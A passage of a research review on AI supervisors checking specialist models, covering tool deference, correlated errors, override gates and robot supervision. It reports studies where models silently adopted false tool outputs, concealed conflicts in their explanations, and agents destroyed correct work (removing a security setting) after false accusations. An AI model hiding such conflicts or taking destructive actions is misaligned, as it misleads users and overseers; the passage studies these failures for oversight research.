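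The arithmetic results are harder to excuse. Three of the four GPT models adopted the false result on more than half of the problems they could solve, and the fourth did so on 49%. In a further test with six models, misplaced deference averaged 39.4% when the false number came from the code tool and 0.2% when the user supplied the same output. The prompts also differed, since the tool version included an instruction to use the code, but the models clearly could reject these numbers.

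Stronger models deferred less in search, though still often. Yang and colleagues tested Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90 of the search questions and found deference rates between 33% and 40%. Among the original 14 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 21%.

### Noticing the error and passing it on

Some models repeated a tool's error even though their reasoning showed signs of it. When Qwen3-30B-Think repeated the code tool's false result, its reasoning mentioned some conflict 88% of the time and contained the correct number 73% of the time, but its answers never warned the user. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning, and most of those came from one model.

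*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated a tool failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so part of the 58.8% may be general suspicion.

Software checks can remedy some quiet failures. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026), Zhan, Zeng and colleagues planted faults in the tools that clinical agents use to read and update patient records. The agents failed 32 to 68% of the time on tasks they could complete without faults. Adding software that verified what the agents read and checked whether uncertain updates had gone through raised their success rate by 14 to 47 percentage points. This works because the software can check the patient record. When an image classifier gives a wrong diagnosis, there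 is no comparable record to check, and running the classifier again on the same image will normally return the same answer.

### Attempts to reduce deference

Yang and colleagues tested three prompt additions on six models. The table shows the share of all false tool outputs that the models adopted, including outputs for questions they could not answer alone.

| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
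|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the output with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicts with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Telling models to compare worked best for search and the sub-agent, but it lowered accuracy with honest tools by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Telling them to verify barely lowered it. Labelling search results as unreliable reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%.

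Further training helped little. The best result came from training a model to prefer a response that resisted a false output over one that accepted it. This lowered adoption of false search results by 4.7 points for one model and by less than 1.5 points for two others. Training only on examples of good behaviour made the models less accurate when the search results were true.

The researchers also examined the internal activations of three models. A simple classifier could use these activations to tell true code output from false almost perfectly. Adding a correction to the activations reduced deference to the tool, but accuracy improved in only one of the models, and strong corrections made all three worse. The information needed to doubt the tool was present in the models, but it did not reliably determine their answers.

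### Deference when the supervisor can see the image

A VLM supervisor has evidence that a search agent lacks, because it can still see the image whatever the specialist reports. *ToolGate* (2026) examined calls to visual tools by an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B. In 309 calls, the agent had the right answer before the tool returned a wrong output. The agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those cases (13.9%). This rate is far below the 56% for search, but the two studies differ in almost every other respect, and *ToolGate* used a VLM to judge which tool outputs were wrong.

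*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested deference on medical images more directly. Four Claude models answered yes/no radiology questions from the image alone. They then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and answered again. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer.

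| Model | False finding from the tool | False finding from a "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

In 16 of 18 cases, Opus 5 gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false. This may have been because it ignored the tool rather than because it was sceptical of it, and a supervisor that ignores the tool would not benefit from a good specialist either. Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in 7 of its 15 cases, so the tool could not have misled it in those. The pilot had only 20 questions, so the percentages are very uncertain.

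The explanations are worrying, even though the study is small. On one image, Opus 5 first described the diaphragm as normally curved. After reading the false radiologist's claim, it described the curve as lost and cited the image as evidence. Roy and colleagues found that models almost never mentioned the conflict when they gave up a correct answer. Someone checking only the final explanation would see a confident reading of the image and no sign that the model had deferred.

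A supervisor can also defer to its specialist almost every time and still do better than if it ignored the specialist. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter language model access to a specialist that classifies research papers using the links between them. The language model adopted the specialist's label about 98% of the time, usually after a single call and without requesting a separate score that flags likely errors. This still helped, because the specialist was much more accurate than the language model working alone. But the language model also copied the specialist's errors in cases where another source of evidence would have been right.

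### Failures that depend on the case

A supervisor could do better than copying one specialist if different specialists fail on different cases. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a chest X-ray system based on this idea in *Mind the Tool Failures*. One tool may detect an enlarged heart well but miss fluid around the lungs, while another has the opposite weakness. Even for a single disease, the better tool can change from one image to the next.

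They measure the opportunity as the gap between two error rates,

Δ = R_single − R_oracle,

where R_single is the average error of the best single tool, and R_oracle is the lowest average error that any rule could reach using the image, the question and all the tools' outputs. A supervisor that always follows the same tool cannot gain any of Δ.

To capture some of it, Gan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general VLM, to call up to six specialists and state the probability p̂ that a disease is present. Its main reward was

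1 − (p̂ − y)²,

where y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not. A confident correct answer earns nearly 1, a confident wrong answer nearly 0, and an answer of 50% earns 0.75 either way.

A second reward compared the final answer with the majority vote of the tools. The supervisor gained 0.1 for a rescue, when it was right and the majority wrong, and lost 0.1 for damage, when it was wrong and the majority right. The average of this reward is 0.1 times the net change in the break-even rule, with the majority vote in place of the specialist.

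The researchers also chose training cases by how much the tools differed. They scored each case by the entropy of the share of tools that were right, the same measure that CARE applies to pixels. The score is highest when half the tools are right and zero when all or none are. They trained the supervisor more often on high-scoring cases, where it could learn which tool to trust. It saw few cases in which every tool was wrong, so it had little practice at rejecting a unanimous mistake.

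The table gives averages over six collections of X-rays, four of which the supervisor had not trained on.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor before training, without tools | 72.9% | 25.7% |
| Best single tool (CheXzero) | 74.7% | 51.0% |
| Best tool for each disease | 73.4% | 51.8% |
| Majority vote | 77.6% | 52.8% |
| Trained supervisor with tools | 82.2% | 57.8% |

The supervisor beat the majority vote, which is the fairest comparison, by about 5 points on both measures. The gain was uneven, and on one of the two training collections the supervisor scored 81.0%, compared with 80.8% for the best tool. The main results don't include a supervisor trained on the same X-rays without tools, so some of the gain could come from learning to read X-rays rather than learning which tools to trust.

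Removing the reward for correcting the majority lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on the three collections used for this test, while choosing training cases at random lowered it by 2.2 points. Practice on cases where the tools disagreed therefore seems to have mattered more than the reward. That may also explain why this training succeeded when Yang and colleagues' training for search mostly failed. The supervisor could learn from the frequent disagreements among six imperfect specialists, whereas the altered search results all supported the same answer.

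### Learning which specialist to trust

The supervisor need not make this choice itself. In the system built by Saha and colleagues, the small network that picks the specialist has 16 to 64 past cases for each candidate, each containing an image, the correct answer and the specialist's own output. From these cases it produces a summary of how the specialist behaves on inputs like the new one. The network combines the summary with the specialist's prediction for the new image and gives the specialist a score r. The probability of choosing specialist j is

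exp(rⱼ) / Σₖ exp(rₖ),

where the sum covers the specialists that can do the task. The system uses the one with the highest probability. During training, only the network changes, and it learns to favour specialists whose answers turn out to be right.

| Task and measure | Best single specialist | Learned choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting disease, Open-I images (F1) | 13.4% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
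| Detecting disease, VinDr images (F1) | 24.8% | 59.9% | 66.2% |
| Writing reports (clinical F1) | 16.3% | 24.2% | 27.7% |
| Locating findings (overlap) | 40.7% | 50.1% | 56.2% |
| Multiple-choice questions (accuracy) | 63.2% | 72.0% | 96.5% |

These gains are large, and most of the ten rival selection methods often did worse than the best specialist alone. But the network was trained on other images from the same collections it was tested on, while the disease detectors were trained on different collections. The network may have learned what disease looks like in those images as well as which specialist to trust. It also receives the specialists' predictions, so when two specialists disagree about whether disease is present, choosing between them amounts to making the diagnosis.

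The "perfect choice" column overstates how much a supervisor can gain by choosing which specialist to trust. If the multiple-choice questions have four options, at least one of thirteen models guessing at random would give the right answer about 98% of the time, so a perfect selector would score about 98% even if the specialists knew nothing. Much of the gap between 72.0% and 96.5% may therefore come from lucky guesses that no real selector could identify.

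### Confidence as a warning

Without such training, a supervisor weak in the field has to look for other signs that a specialist is wrong. The simplest sign is the specialist's stated confidence, but specialists are often overconfident on unfamiliar images. CARE's answering model had this problem when its confidence was used to decide whether GPT-5 could overrule it. The supervisor's own confidence may be no more reliable, especially after it has read the specialist's answer.

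Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that tools returning evidence raise a model's overconfidence, while tools that verify a step reduce it. They asked a 3-billion-parameter language model how sure it was of its answers, with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in wrong answers was 88% without tools, 90% when prompted to search and 95% after training to search. In mathematics, where it could run code, the corresponding figures were 97%, 91% and 89%.

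The evidence for this is fairly thin. The study compared search on factual questions with code on mathematics, so the subject changed along with the tool. Prompting the model to use code also cut its accuracy on that mathematics set from 63% to 49%, and failed programs might have lowered its confidence. Even after the improvement, 89% confidence in wrong answers is much too high. But if the distinction is right, it is bad news for supervisors, because a specialist that names a disease supplies evidence without giving the supervisor a way to verify it.

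Training can make confidence more informative. Xuan and colleagues rewarded a search agent according to its stated confidence q:

- for a right answer, 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- for a wrong answer, −β₂q²

The positive constants β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the score. A right answer scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so the agent cannot gain by giving a wrong answer with low confidence. The calibration training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 68% and made confidence up to 17% better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The best version kept accuracy competitive. Nobody has shown that this would work for a supervisor judging medical specialist models.

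### When specialists share their mistakes

Disagreement between specialists is a more useful warning than confidence, but it cannot reveal the mistakes they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It applies equally to two specialists answering yes/no questions:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

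Here p₁ and p₂ are the two specialists' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each specialist is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and disagreement exposes 90% of each specialist's errors. If ρ is 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases, and disagreement exposes 45%. When the specialists agree, their answer is wrong 6% of the time, up from 1.2% with independent errors.

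Real specialists can be strongly correlated. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, tested models that outline structures in medical images. They built the models on 11 existing image encoders, the parts that turn an image into features, and trained a small output layer for each on the same labelled images. They then estimated how many independent models a group of M is worth:

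M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ],

where ρ is now the average correlation between the models' failures. Four models with different encoders were worth only 1.6 to 2.9 independent ones, depending on the task. Some of this happens because certain images are hard for every model. Models built on the same encoder were much more alike than the rest, and fine-tuning different encoders on the same task sometimes made their results more correlated.

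Choosing specialists from different developers may not solve the problem. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests on language models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the models' judgements. Better models may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *OPERA* (2026), a system for biomedical images, still treats high agreement among its specialists as a sign of reliability, although the paper acknowledges that shared training data often breaks the assumption of independence.

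Checking for inconsistency works somewhat better. A supervisor can ask whether a lung contains fluid and then whether it is free of fluid. A specialist that says yes to both has made a mistake, whatever its training data. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite claims in this way and found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two language models both accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one model was wrong without contradicting itself. Specialists trained on the same mislabelled images could easily share a mistake of this kind, and this check would miss it.

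Shared training data weakens past reliability less than it weakens the other signals, because past reliability compares specialists with the truth instead of with one another. If a hospital checks 1,000 cases on which two specialists agreed and finds 60 errors, that 6% error rate already includes the mistakes they share. The cases must come from outside the shared training data and resemble the ones the specialists will see. In the experiments by Gan and colleagues, CheXagent was the most accurate tool on the two collections used to train the supervisor, at 79% and 81%, but it scored only about 50% on three of the other four. A supervisor that trusted CheXagent because of its earlier record would have done badly on those three.

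Even a good record of a specialist's past performance shows how often it errs on a type of case, not which particular case is wrong. Wang and Vemuri estimated how much a selector could gain from four standard clues, including the specialist's confidence and whether neighbouring papers had different labels. Always choosing the best available answer would have raised accuracy from 48% to 66%, but the best selectors they could build from those clues achieved a sixth to a third of that gain.

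## Rules for when a supervisor may overrule

A supervisor that can't tell which of a specialist's answers are wrong may still do less harm if a rule limits when it can overrule the specialist. Sapkota and colleagues' rule lets the supervisor choose only among the specialists' candidate answers. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested a different kind of rule, called an evidence gate, which lets the supervisor give any answer, but only after it has shown that the original one is wrong.

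### Evidence before an override

In Ali's study, which uses only text tasks, one language model proposes a decision and another reviews it. Each task gives a table of seven options and two duties, the first of which takes priority. In the policy tasks, seven fictional people each have an ideal policy, and an option's distance from that ideal measures how much the person dislikes it. The first duty is to keep the option within a maximum distance of one protected person's ideal. The second is to choose the option with the smallest total distance for everyone from those that meet this limit. In the portfolio tasks, the options are sets of public projects. A portfolio is eligible if it stays within budget and covers enough of a protected group, and the best one is the eligible portfolio with the greatest public benefit.

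A proposal can therefore be correct, violating (it breaks the first duty) or improvable (it meets the first duty, but a better option exists). Ali planted one proposal of each kind in 96 policy tasks and 96 portfolio tasks. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, reviewed the proposals.

The reviewer fills in a form, stating whether the proposal breaks the first duty, recommending an option and copying out the relevant figures for the proposal and the recommended option. Ali then applied two rules to the same completed form. Under broad authority, the recommendation always becomes the decision. Under the gate, it does so only if a program confirms from the task's data that the proposal breaks the first duty and the recommended option doesn't. Because the review is identical in both cases, any difference in the result comes from the reviewer's authority.

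| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals the gate saved (of 96) | Repairs of violating proposals it blocked (net) | Repairs of improvable proposals it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen | 85 | 0 | 2 |
| Policy | Mistral | 85 | 0 | 6 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | 57 | 2 | 49 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | 39 | 0 | 84 |

(A repair here means reaching the best option.)

By design, the gate prevents a reviewer from spoiling a correct proposal, but also from improving one that already meets the first duty. In the experiment, both reviewers spoiled nearly every correct proposal on the policy tasks and improved almost none, so the gate blocked few improvements. On the portfolio tasks, the reviewers were good at finding better options, but the gate blocked most of them.

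The choice between the two rules depends on how often the proposals are already right. Suppose no proposal breaks the first duty. By the break-even rule, broad authority loses accuracy if pf is greater than (1 − p)sc, so the gate is better whenever

p > sc / (f + sc).

With Qwen as reviewer, this threshold is 2.3% for the policy tasks and 46% for the portfolio tasks. With Mistral, it is 6.6% and 68%. Even with the same reviewer, whether a gate is appropriate can clearly depend on the kind of task.

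Ali also let the models make their own proposals on the policy tasks. Qwen found the best option in 8 of 96 tasks and Mistral in 4. With broad authority, Qwen's review corrected two errors but made seven of its eight right answers wrong. Mistral's review corrected six errors and made all four of its right answers wrong, for a net gain of two. With the gate, Qwen corrected one error and made no right answers wrong, while Mistral's number of right answers didn't change.

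### Giving the reviewer an explicit choice

The original form always required a recommendation, which could have pushed reviewers to change the proposal. Ali therefore repeated 48 of the policy tasks with a menu that let reviewers keep the proposal, replace it or escalate the case.

| Proposal (48 of each) | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Retained all 48 | Replaced all 48 |
| Improvable | Retained all 48 | Replaced 46, of which 30 became optimal and 5 broke the first duty |
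| Violating | Retained 19 and made 27 compliant | Made 47 compliant |

With the menu, Qwen stopped spoiling correct work, but it also stopped improving anything and let 19 violations through. Mistral did slightly worse than before, because under the old form it had left a few correct proposals unchanged. A designer who tested the menu only on Qwen would have concluded that it was a safeguard. Neither model escalated any cases.

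Adding the gate to the menu made no difference for Qwen. The gate can only block overrides, so it couldn't correct the 19 violations Qwen had retained. For Mistral, it preserved all 48 correct proposals and prevented the five new violations, but it also blocked the 30 useful repairs.

Asking for more evidence didn't reliably help either. When the form also required the total distance of the recommended option, Qwen chose the best option less often (17 times in 288, down from 23). Mistral chose it more often (34 times, up from 24), but complied with the first duty less often (94.4% of the time, down from 99.0%).

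The gate misses every error that doesn't break the protected rule. It would also be hard to use on images because, unlike Ali's tables, they don't give a program correct figures to check a claim against. And if whoever writes the rule leaves something out, the gate will reliably keep the supervisor from overruling proposals that get that thing wrong.

### Criticism that makes an agent spoil its own work

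A supervisor that can't overrule a specialist can still cause errors. If it sends work back with a criticism, a specialist built on a language model may defer to the criticism and change a correct answer to a wrong one.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures this behaviour in general-purpose agents that work on files and software services. In each of 365 tasks, the agent starts from, or first produces, work that the researchers have verified as correct. It then reads a false claim, in a message or document, that this work caused a later problem. The facts that would disprove the claim are on an outside system the agent can't reach, but the files contain evidence in favour of the existing work. The right response is therefore to leave the work alone and ask for the missing facts. To measure damage, the researchers replay later events, such as 60 attempts to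 connect securely to a website, and count the failures.

The tests covered 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The accusations led to damage in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 48.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, the highest rate. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it had no replacement certificate and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but then removed it.

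Citing the evidence for leaving the work unchanged did not always stop a model from damaging it. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7% of its runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited that evidence. Weaker models more often agreed that they were at fault and then acted on that.

Two findings are worrying for systems with a supervisor. Accusations from someone in authority caused more harm than those that relied on other kinds of pressure, and a supervisor has authority over its specialists. The agents were also somewhat worse at defending work they had just finished than earlier work that came with saved evidence, and a specialist whose answer comes straight back for review has to defend work it has just finished.

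Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four different agent programs.

| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent accepted the blame | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| An instruction to demand new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Software that blocks destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms again | 23.1% | 11.9% |
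| The same software, active only when the transcript shows signs of a false confession or ignored evidence | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The last safeguard cut the average share of failed events by 74%. It is unknown how often it would make an agent reject true accusations, because every accusation in the benchmark was false and a rule that rejected all criticism would have scored perfectly. It could do so often. The safeguard tells the agent to accept only evidence it can check in its own files, and in these tasks the decisive facts were always outside those files, so the agent would have rejected a true accusation about the same work too. Mao and colleagues leave warranted accusations to future work.

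### Supervising a task while it runs

A supervisor can also step in before an agent finishes. Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this in *ReplayRCA* on small models that handle refunds, product recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. Just over half of the failed runs came from tasks that also involved images, such as QR codes and handwritten forms.

The supervisor follows a recorded run and sees each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it happens. It can let the action proceed or replace it with one other action. It can intervene only once per run, and it isn't told whether the run will fail. After an intervention, the original agent continues alone.

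Canale and Soulis replayed each intervention five times and measured how often the agent then succeeded. They subtracted the agent's success rate when it repeated its original action from the same point, so the supervisor gets no credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway. They also subtracted five points for each interruption. The net damage prevented is the average result over 62 failing and 25 succeeding runs.

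| Supervisor | Net damage prevented | Failing runs in which it intervened | Gain on failing runs, before the charge | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 points | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

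The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, so s in the break-even rule was close to 1, but they rescued fewer than half of those runs, so c was roughly 0.3 to 0.45. Their main weakness was choosing the right correction at the right moment, rather than detecting failures.

False alarms did almost no harm, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. This is an advantage of replacing one step rather than the final answer. But Canale and Soulis had picked successful runs that still succeeded at least 80% of the time after a restart. An unnecessary intervention could do more harm to a less stable run.

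Failures are also far more common in this test than in most real work. Judging by the figures, GPT-6 Luna gained about 28 points on each failing run and lost 0.8 points on each successful one, after a five-point penalty for each interruption. It would do net harm only if fewer than about 3% of runs were heading for failure, though that threshold depends on whether the penalty is fair.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished statistically level with the leader even though it had produced 41 of the 62 failing runs, so it was largely supervising its own mistakes. Shared blind spots should have made this difficult, but the failures often came from overlooking a fact, such as an unread memo, which a model may well notice on a second look. There is less reason to expect this when the model lacks the knowledge to recognise an error.

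GPT-6.1 Sol was the weakest live supervisor but among the best at diagnosing the same failures afterwards. When it could read the whole run and knew the run had failed, its single correction gained 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 live. Most of its live interventions made the agent read a document or record, often early in the run, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear gap. Still, a designer who chose a supervisor for its ability to explain failures could have picked the weakest of the five live supervisors.

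### Letting the supervisor withhold an answer

A supervisor with more limited power can only replace a doubtful answer with "I don't know". Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this with 2,079 questions about images and long documents. They made almost half of the questions unanswerable, for example by masking part of a diagram or adding a caption that contradicted the text. One VLM answered each question, and a second, the verifier, either approved the answer or abstained. The table shows the results when the instructions didn't press the models to abstain.

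| Questions | Model in both roles | Answerable questions it got right, alone → with verifier | Unanswerable questions it declined, alone → with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% → 38.2% | 1.2% → 82.9% |
| Science and medicine | GPT-5 | 68.3% → 53.6% | 4.9% → 61.7% |
| Science and medicine | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% → 36.0% | 4.0% → 56.2% |
| Long documents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3% → 46.2% | 17.0% → 85.2% |
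| Long documents | GPT-5 | 62.9% → 55.8% | 2.0% → 69.4% |
| Long documents | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 58.2% → 45.0% | 3.6% → 64.4% |

Without the verifier, the models almost never declined to answer. The verifier overruled the answering model in 27 to 52% of cases, depending on the set-up. This lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 23 points, and the verifier still let through 15 to 44% of the answers to unanswerable questions.

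If declining an unanswerable question is worth as much as correctly answering an answerable one, the verifier is worth using only when at least 10 to 24% of questions are unanswerable, depending on the model and question set. This threshold leaves out the wrong answers to answerable questions that the verifier also withheld, which is a further benefit. A hospital or farm where nearly every image is usable could fall below the threshold.

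A second model may not be necessary. Claude achieved a better overall balance on both sets of questions with a stronger prompt and no verifier. GPT-5 benefited from the verifier on the science questions but not on the documents. Letting the two models exchange up to three rounds of feedback didn't help overall.

A supervisor would most need to abstain when its specialists disagree, but abstention is weakest when the evidence is contradictory. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, with a strong warning against guessing, the model declined 86.4% of questions when the relevant evidence was missing from a document, but only 37.6% when the document contained contradictory evidence. When it didn't decline in the contradictory cases, it tended to reconcile the conflict and answer.

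### Checks that need no model

Detecting some errors requires no judgement. *EchoMERIT* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart ultrasound system in which ordinary software reviews the work. A language model plans the analysis, specialist models measure the heart, and a calculator applies 16 standard formulas. Before the system releases an answer, the software checks whether the planner used the required formula, consulted the relevant clinical guideline, cited a valid measurement and used consistent units. It also flags conflicts between specialist models, such as two estimates of the ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps with each beat) that differ by ten points or more.

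If the planner has skipped a formula or confused centimetres with millimetres, the software reports the fault and allows up to two more attempts. If the answer still fails, the system logs the problem and releases the answer anyway. If the question is about a condition that the specialists don't cover, the software forces a refusal.

Liang and colleagues added the software checks to a small planner, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on 242 questions about full exams. With the checks, the planner refused all 32 unsupported questions, up from 22, but its accuracy on the 210 answerable questions stayed at 54.8%. Adding written guidance on how to interpret the specialists' outputs and carry out common tasks raised that accuracy to 63.8%, with or without the checks. On a separate set of text questions that supplied the measurements, the checks raised accuracy from 74.0% to 79.2%. The checks catch faulty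 procedure, but a calculation that passes them can still start from a wrong measurement.

Another test used Qwen3-8B itself as the verifier instead of the software, with the written guidance in both versions. With the model as verifier, the system got 133 answerable questions right and refused 29 of the 32 unsupported ones. With the software, it got 134 right, refused all 32, and ran faster. The advantage is modest, and the test favours the software because its scope check looks for exactly this kind of unsupported question.

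General models did worse when Liang and colleagues asked them to correct a specialist's measurements. The specialist's estimates of ejection fraction were off by an average of 6.4 points on 120 ultrasound clips. Qwen3-VL-8B's corrections raised the average error to 6.8 points, and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B's raised it to 7.5. MedGemma also made the estimates worse, and LLaVA-Video left the average error almost unchanged. None of the four models had any training for the task.

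A small network trained to predict the specialists' errors did better. It still overrides the specialists, adjusting each measurement according to which parts of the image influenced it. In a larger test with three specialists, it reduced the average error from 5.2 to 4.4 points, though it made about 40% of individual estimates worse.

*A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification* (Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler tool from Ulm that takes the final judgement away from the general model. The tool answers questions about CT slices, such as "Is the liver left of the spleen?" Software, with help from a VLM if necessary, turns the question into two organs and a relation. A specialist detector finds the organs, and a program compares the positions of their centres to decide whether the relation holds.

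With Qwen2-VL as its general model, this system answered 94.1% of 938 questions correctly. Qwen2-VL alone scored 51.6%, about the same as guessing. The comparison slightly favors the system because the detector, unlike Qwen2-VL, had trained on data from other patients in the same benchmark. Both general models in the study are also old.

Abel and colleagues traced each of the 55 remaining errors to its source and found that none came from the geometry. The detector placed an organ badly in 28 cases and failed to detect an organ in 12. The other 15 errors came from misreading the question.

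### Deciding what a check can settle

The designers of both systems decided in advance which questions a program could answer. A supervisor that encounters new rules or claims would have to decide this for itself. For example, if a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can compare the two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement.

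Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) to sort 832 such conditions into those that a fixed check can settle and those that need judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but not on conditions taken from the EU's AI Act and US financial guidance. Of 231 of these, GPT-4o classed 41 as checkable, while Llama classed 145 as checkable.

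The models' ranking by caution changed with the material. On 73 rules for a working credit agent, GPT-4o became the least cautious of the four. It wrongly classed 71% of the conditions that needed judgement as checkable, compared with 29% for Claude Opus. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did so for 92%. These percentages are rough because they come from only 24 conditions, but all the models erred in the same direction.

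It is more dangerous for a model to send a question of judgement to a program than to send a simple date comparison to a judge, which only wastes a little money. The program will approve cases that nobody has assessed, and no one will know to check them.

Agreement among the models gives limited protection against error. When all four called a regulatory condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time, but on the credit agent's rules they were right only 83% of the time because they shared a mistake. Rhodes also tried writing a program for each condition and accepting it if its verdicts matched those of another model. Programs that matched more closely on one set of cases also matched more closely on new ones, but their conditions were hardly more likely to be actually checkable, because the test measured how well a program could imitate a model's judgement.

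Rhodes's alternative, COVER, tests the program itself. The program may read only data that the agent can't write. For example, if a rule forbids the agent to record a customer's consent without having it, the program can't check the consent field, because the agent fills in that field and could record consent the customer never gave. COVER also requires that the program's verdict can change when the data change, and that it stays the same when only the wording changes.

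| Method, on the credit agent's 73 rules | Conditions given to a program | Of these, wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| All four models agree | 41 | 7 |
| COVER | 20 | 3 |

COVER more than halved the number of unsafe decisions, but mainly by accepting fewer conditions, since its error rate was only slightly lower (15% against 17%). It accepted 17 of the 49 conditions that a program could have settled, so a model would still have to judge the other 32.

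## Robots: a general model directing motion policies

A supervisor of robots can often tell from a camera image whether a specialist succeeded. The image shows, for example, whether the cup is in the gripper, and recognizing this takes no training in robotics. The medical and agricultural supervisors above had no time limit for assessing a still image, but a robot may keep moving while its supervisor works out a response.

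### Models that turn images into movement

The specialist in these systems is often a vision-language-action (VLA) model. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the lemon in the bowl", and returns motor commands. Roboticists call a model that does this a motion policy. Most of the experiments below use π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. On a typical tabletop arm, each of its commands sets a target position for seven joints and opens or closes the gripper. π0.5 issues commands in batches of eight, and the arm carries out 15 commands a second, so a batch lasts about half a second.

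Batches of commands make movement smoother, but *VLA-Corrector* (2026) points out that the robot can keep executing outdated commands after the scene has changed. VLAs also tend to lack a way to monitor their own work. According to *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), small disturbances can therefore add up over a long task until it fails. π0.5 doesn't signal when it has finished, so something else has to stop it.

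### MAESTRO: a supervisor that writes code

*MAESTRO* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the University of Pennsylvania in which a VLM directs a robot by writing programs. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and the figures here come from its latest revision. The VLM is Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google adapted for reasoning about robots, so it is not a purely general model.

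The VLM receives an instruction and an image, divides the task into steps and writes Python code for the first one. The code can call tools that outline objects, estimate depth, propose grasps, plan a path without collisions, or calculate distances and rotations. After the code runs, the VLM receives the code's text output, the robot's position and a new image. It judges whether the step succeeded, then either writes code for the next step or rewrites the code for the failed one. In one trial, the gripper closed too high to pick up a whiteboard eraser. The VLM identified the fault from the image and the arm's position and changed one line of code to lower the grasp. The second attempt succeeded.

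Some tool outputs, such as the position and orientation of a proposed grasp, are hard for the VLM to check as raw numbers. MAESTRO therefore draws the grasp onto the camera image and returns the picture, so the VLM can check before the arm moves whether the gripper would take a knife by the handle or the blade.

Shi and colleagues compared MAESTRO with two VLAs and with a simpler agent based on Google's published design. The simpler agent uses the same VLM and also writes code in a loop, but the VLM must locate objects and work out how to grasp them by itself. Each system attempted each task in five different settings, and human reviewers scored how far it got.

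| Task | Simpler agent | π0 | π0.5 | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a bowl | 83.6% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 98.0% |
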